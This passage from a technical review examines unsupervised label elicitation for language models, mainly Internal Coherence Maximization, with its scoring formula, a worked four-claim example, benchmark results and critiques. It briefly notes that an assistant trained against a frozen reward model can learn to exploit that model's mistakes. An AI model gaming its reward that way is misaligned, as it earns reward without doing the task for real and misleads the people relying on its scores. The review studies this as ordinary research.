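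*Rubric Curriculum RL* gives a more hopeful result for frozen self-judges. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had the initial Qwen3-4B compare pairs of replies on one criterion at a time, and rewarded each reply by the share of comparisons it won. They started with one criterion and added another every 50 steps, giving the newest criterion half of the total weight. The model's HealthBench score improved by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. When replies were scored one at a time with the same changing criteria, the improvement was 13.4%, so on health questions adding criteria gradually mattered more than comparing replies in pairs.

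However, the 13 criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics, so people had already decided what a good reply should contain. CaT does the reverse, having the model supply the criteria and an outside judge apply them.

One CaT experiment came close to removing both. Jayalath and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with another Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, so the judge was no stronger than the policy. The trained model scored 48% on HealthBench, against 54% when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge. A different model, Llama 3 70B, graded both runs, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The paper doesn't give the untrained model's score under that grader, so we can't tell whether training with the 8B judge improved the model.

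## Labels chosen to be consistent across questions: Internal Coherence Maximization

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) compares labels across different questions, whereas majority voting and Compute as Teacher compare several answers to the same question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM for judgements such as whether a solution is correct or which of two replies is more helpful. If a model can partly distinguish true claims from false ones, a few correctly labelled claims should help it predict the labels of others. ICM searches for the labels that the model can best predict from one another, and uses them as training data in place of human labels.

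### The scoring formula

Each item $x_i$ is a claim, and its label $y_i$ is True or False. ICM puts all the other items and their labels in the prompt and reads off the probability that a base model (one trained only to predict text) gives to $y_i$. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability of the labelled set $D$. The full score also subtracts a point for each contradiction:

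$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - \sum_{i,j} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be true, and "A is better than B" needs the opposite label from "B is better than A". Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$ and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

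The consistency term stops ICM from labelling everything True. Those labels would score very well on mutual predictability, because a model that sees only True labels in its prompt predicts another True with near certainty. SRT's model failed in a similar way when it answered "1" to every problem. Without the consistency term, ICM labelled everything True almost every time on one dataset of paired replies, but rarely on a dataset of common misconceptions.

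### The search on four claims

The number of possible labellings doubles with each item, so ICM can't score them all. It uses simulated annealing, a search that tolerates some bad steps early on:

1. Give random labels to eight items.
2. Pick an item, new or already labelled, and give it the label that the model considers most probable given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent labellings of the conflicting pair and choose the one with the best score.
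4. Accept the change if the score rises. If it falls by $\Delta$, accept with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and declines during the search.

Take four claims: 17 + 8 is 25, 17 + 8 is 26, 6 × 7 is 42, and 6 × 7 is 48. Suppose the model gives a claim's correct label a probability of 0.9 when the other three labels are correct, 0.7 when two are, 0.4 when one is and 0.2 when none is. These probabilities are invented, but they reflect the way a model tends to follow the examples in its prompt. The mutual predictability is then:

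| Correct labels | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.42 |
| 3 | −3.37 |
| 2 | −4.24 |
| 1 | −3.14 |
| 0 | −0.89 |

Suppose the search starts with the claim that 17 + 8 is 25 labelled False, the claim that it is 26 labelled True, and both labels for 6 × 7 correct. The search picks the claim that 17 + 8 is 25. Two of the other three labels are correct, so the model predicts True. Both answers to 17 + 8 are now labelled True, which is a contradiction, and the best consistent fix is to label 26 False. All four labels are now correct, and the score has risen.

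Now suppose only the last claim starts with the correct label, False. If the search picks that claim, the model is given the other three labels, all wrong, and assigns True a higher probability than False. Changing the label to True creates no contradiction and raises mutual predictability from −3.14 to −0.89, so ICM accepts the change. All four labels are now wrong, and whichever claim the search picks next, the model assigns the higher probability to its current label.

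Real models seem to resist this better than the invented one. When Wen and colleagues started with only wrong labels on the misconceptions dataset, accuracy fell only moderately. A pretrained model has already learned what "True" and "False" mean, which probably pulls the search back towards correct labels.

### Mathematics, truthfulness and helpfulness

The main experiments used Llama base models and three datasets, each with about 2,000 to 2,600 training items. GSM8K items are proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, to be judged correct or incorrect. TruthfulQA items are answers to questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Alpaca items are pairs of replies that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives accuracy in percent. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is an older method that searches for a direction inside the network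 that separates a claim from its negation.

| Test | Base model, no examples | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 |

Training on ICM's labels matched training on gold labels and beat training on labels from crowdworkers. ICM also beat human labels at guessing a blogger's gender, which models do much better than people.

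The TruthfulQA result isn't fully unsupervised, however. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, points out that the consistency rule relied on gold labels. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if their gold labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same gold label, so ICM must label all four True or all four False. Only one city can be the biggest, so the rule reveals that all four are False.

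The low starting scores also exaggerate the gains. The original prompts ended with a stray space, and removing it improved the base model's accuracy. More importantly, the examples in a prompt help even when their labels are random. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one point of prompting with gold labels. Across the datasets, examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many gold-labelled ones. Matching gold labels on these datasets is therefore not a demanding test, for much the same reason that random rewards were a revealing control for Qwen.

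Shrivastava and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, which reuses the model's predictions as examples in the next prompt and removes contradictions after each round. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap when used with prompting and 91% to 99% when used with fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues had considered mutual predictability the main reason for ICM's success. In a comment on the post announcing ICM, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the mentor of the follow-up project said they had become more sceptical of this explanation. The experiments suggest that ICM's elaborate search is unnecessary, but they don't rule out the explanation, because predicting each label from earlier ones tends to make the labels mutually predictable anyway.

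The search also takes a lot of compute, because each step recomputes the probability of every label already in the set. At TruthfulQA's average of 2.5 steps per item, labelling 128 items takes roughly 20,000 passes through the model.

Internal Coherence Maximization may also be unreliable. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code with settings that the original authors confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 items.

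With about 30,000 training items instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained around 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new from a large set of gold labels, whereas unsupervised labels only bring out what it had already learned. They didn't test ICM on a training set this large.

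### A reward model and an assistant

A reward model learns from labelled pairs of replies to predict which reply people would prefer, and reinforcement learning can use its scores as rewards. In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues built a reward model from the preference data for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used ICM to label 6,000 of the nearly 400,000 pairs, trained an initial reward model on those, and used it to label the rest. They then trained the final reward model on the full set. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better reply higher, the final model scored 75.0%, while a model trained on the human labels scored 72.2%.

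They then trained one assistant with each reward model for 20,000 episodes. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons, but the judge was another reward model, the one used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither assistant came close to the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one.

The revised paper repeats the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM and 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. This time, the resulting assistant only matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

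The reward models help explain the change. With 5,000 pairs, ICM slightly outperformed human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, hard chat questions and mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human labels evidently contained information that ICM couldn't recover from the base model. ICM was more useful when human labels were scarce. Training on 5,000 ICM labels beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet.

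These labels stay fixed during reinforcement learning, but the assistant can still learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as with other frozen scorers.

### Salience and context length

ICM can recover only concepts that are salient to the base model, meaning those it readily uses to tell the items apart. Wen and colleagues showed this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than chance at predicting which of two poems was preferred. The model can recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the unlabelled poems indicates that the word matters, and poems can be ranked coherently in many other ways.

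The other limit is the context window, the amount of text that a model can process at once. The original method has to fit many labelled items into one prompt, but a single item of assistant data can be thousands of tokens long. A later variant avoids this problem by splitting the data into parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a model on the labels of all the other parts and uses that model to relabel the items in the part left out. Within each group of related items, it keeps the most confident label and makes the others consistent with it. The variant does not reject changes that lower the score, so it is closer to repeated self-training than to the original search.

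### Coherent but false labels

ICM has no direct measure of truth, so any set of mutually supporting claims can score well. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares mutual predictability with the joint probability of all the labels. A variation on its example about sauces shows why the difference matters. Suppose 1% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. Everyone else is equally likely to choose mustard or something else for burgers and, independently, ketchup or something else for fries.

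Mayonnaise on both foods has a joint probability of 0.01, while mustard on one and ketchup on the other has a joint probability of about 0.25. But mayonnaise on one food guarantees mayonnaise on the other, so that pair gets the maximum mutual predictability score of 0. Mustard and ketchup each predict the other with a probability of only 0.5, so they score −1.39. A conspiracy theory could get the highest score in the same way, however few people believe it, if each of its claims makes the others likely.

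Optimising the joint probability avoids this problem but can still fail. Qiu and colleagues tried a related method on GSM8K with a small Llama model, and in early runs its answers sometimes collapsed. They suspect the model had moved towards answers that were coherent but had low accuracy. Drawing half of the new answers from the model's initial prompt made the runs more stable. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The higher figure of 45.9% averages the best round of each run, and identifying that round requires the correct answers.

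*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) builds datasets with misleading patterns to test several unsupervised methods. It doesn't test ICM, but it does test bootstrapped prompting, which reuses predictions as examples and needs less compute than ICM.

- **A professor's opinion.** Each mathematics prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy.
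- **Politics and truth.** When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from bootstrapped prompting still matched left- or right-wing leaning better than they matched the facts.
- **Toxic and sexual comments.** When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, most methods tended to pick out toxic ones. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception.
- **Rare threats.** At least 99% of the command sequences in some training sets were harmless. None of the unsupervised methods then had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random harmless sequence as safer than a random malicious one, where guessing would give 50%.
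- **Questions without a correct answer.** The methods were about as confident in their labels for political opinions as in those for arithmetic.

ICM's explicit search for coherence might make it more or less vulnerable than bootstrapped prompting to patterns that are more salient than the truth. But its scoring formula favours the truth over such a pattern only if the pattern breaks a consistency rule.

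### Moral judgements and group opinions

ICM may work better on questions about what people think than on questions of fact, since a base model is trained on so many opinions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to moral judgements with four open models. Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with human labels rose from 65% to 86% on everyday morality, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

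They also report that ICM cut errors on statements about human rights from 11.97% to 4.1%. That result is less convincing because the desired response is always to affirm the right, so a method that drifts towards calling everything True would do very well.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to predict the opinions of national and political groups. On questions about 13 countries, Llama-3.1-70B was 71.7% accurate with examples labelled by ICM and 71.2% accurate with gold labels. On questions about American political groups, the scores were 81.9% and 81.0%, respectively.

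They also altered ICM's labels at random while keeping the same number correct. Accuracy on both tests fell by about eight points, and Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect on their own benchmarks. Random errors therefore did more harm here than ICM's own, despite the finding that shared errors are more harmful than random ones. This is probably because ICM's mistakes are ones the model would make anyway, whereas random mistakes contradict what it has learned and make the examples harder to follow. The comparison shows that coherent labels are easier for a model to use, but it does not show that coherence makes them true.

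Averaging obscures some failures. ICM gave no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and accuracy for Brazil fell. With the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, using ICM's examples gave worse results than using no examples on three of four datasets.

For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues added the true answer to the question ICM was least certain about in each of four training splits, then ran the search again. These four labels raised accuracy by more than 30 points, to 70%. Accuracy reached only 42% when they added true answers to randomly chosen questions instead. The first search had apparently found labels that were consistent with each other but misrepresented Nigerian opinion, and a few human labels were enough to lead it to more accurate ones. The experiment used a single random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain.
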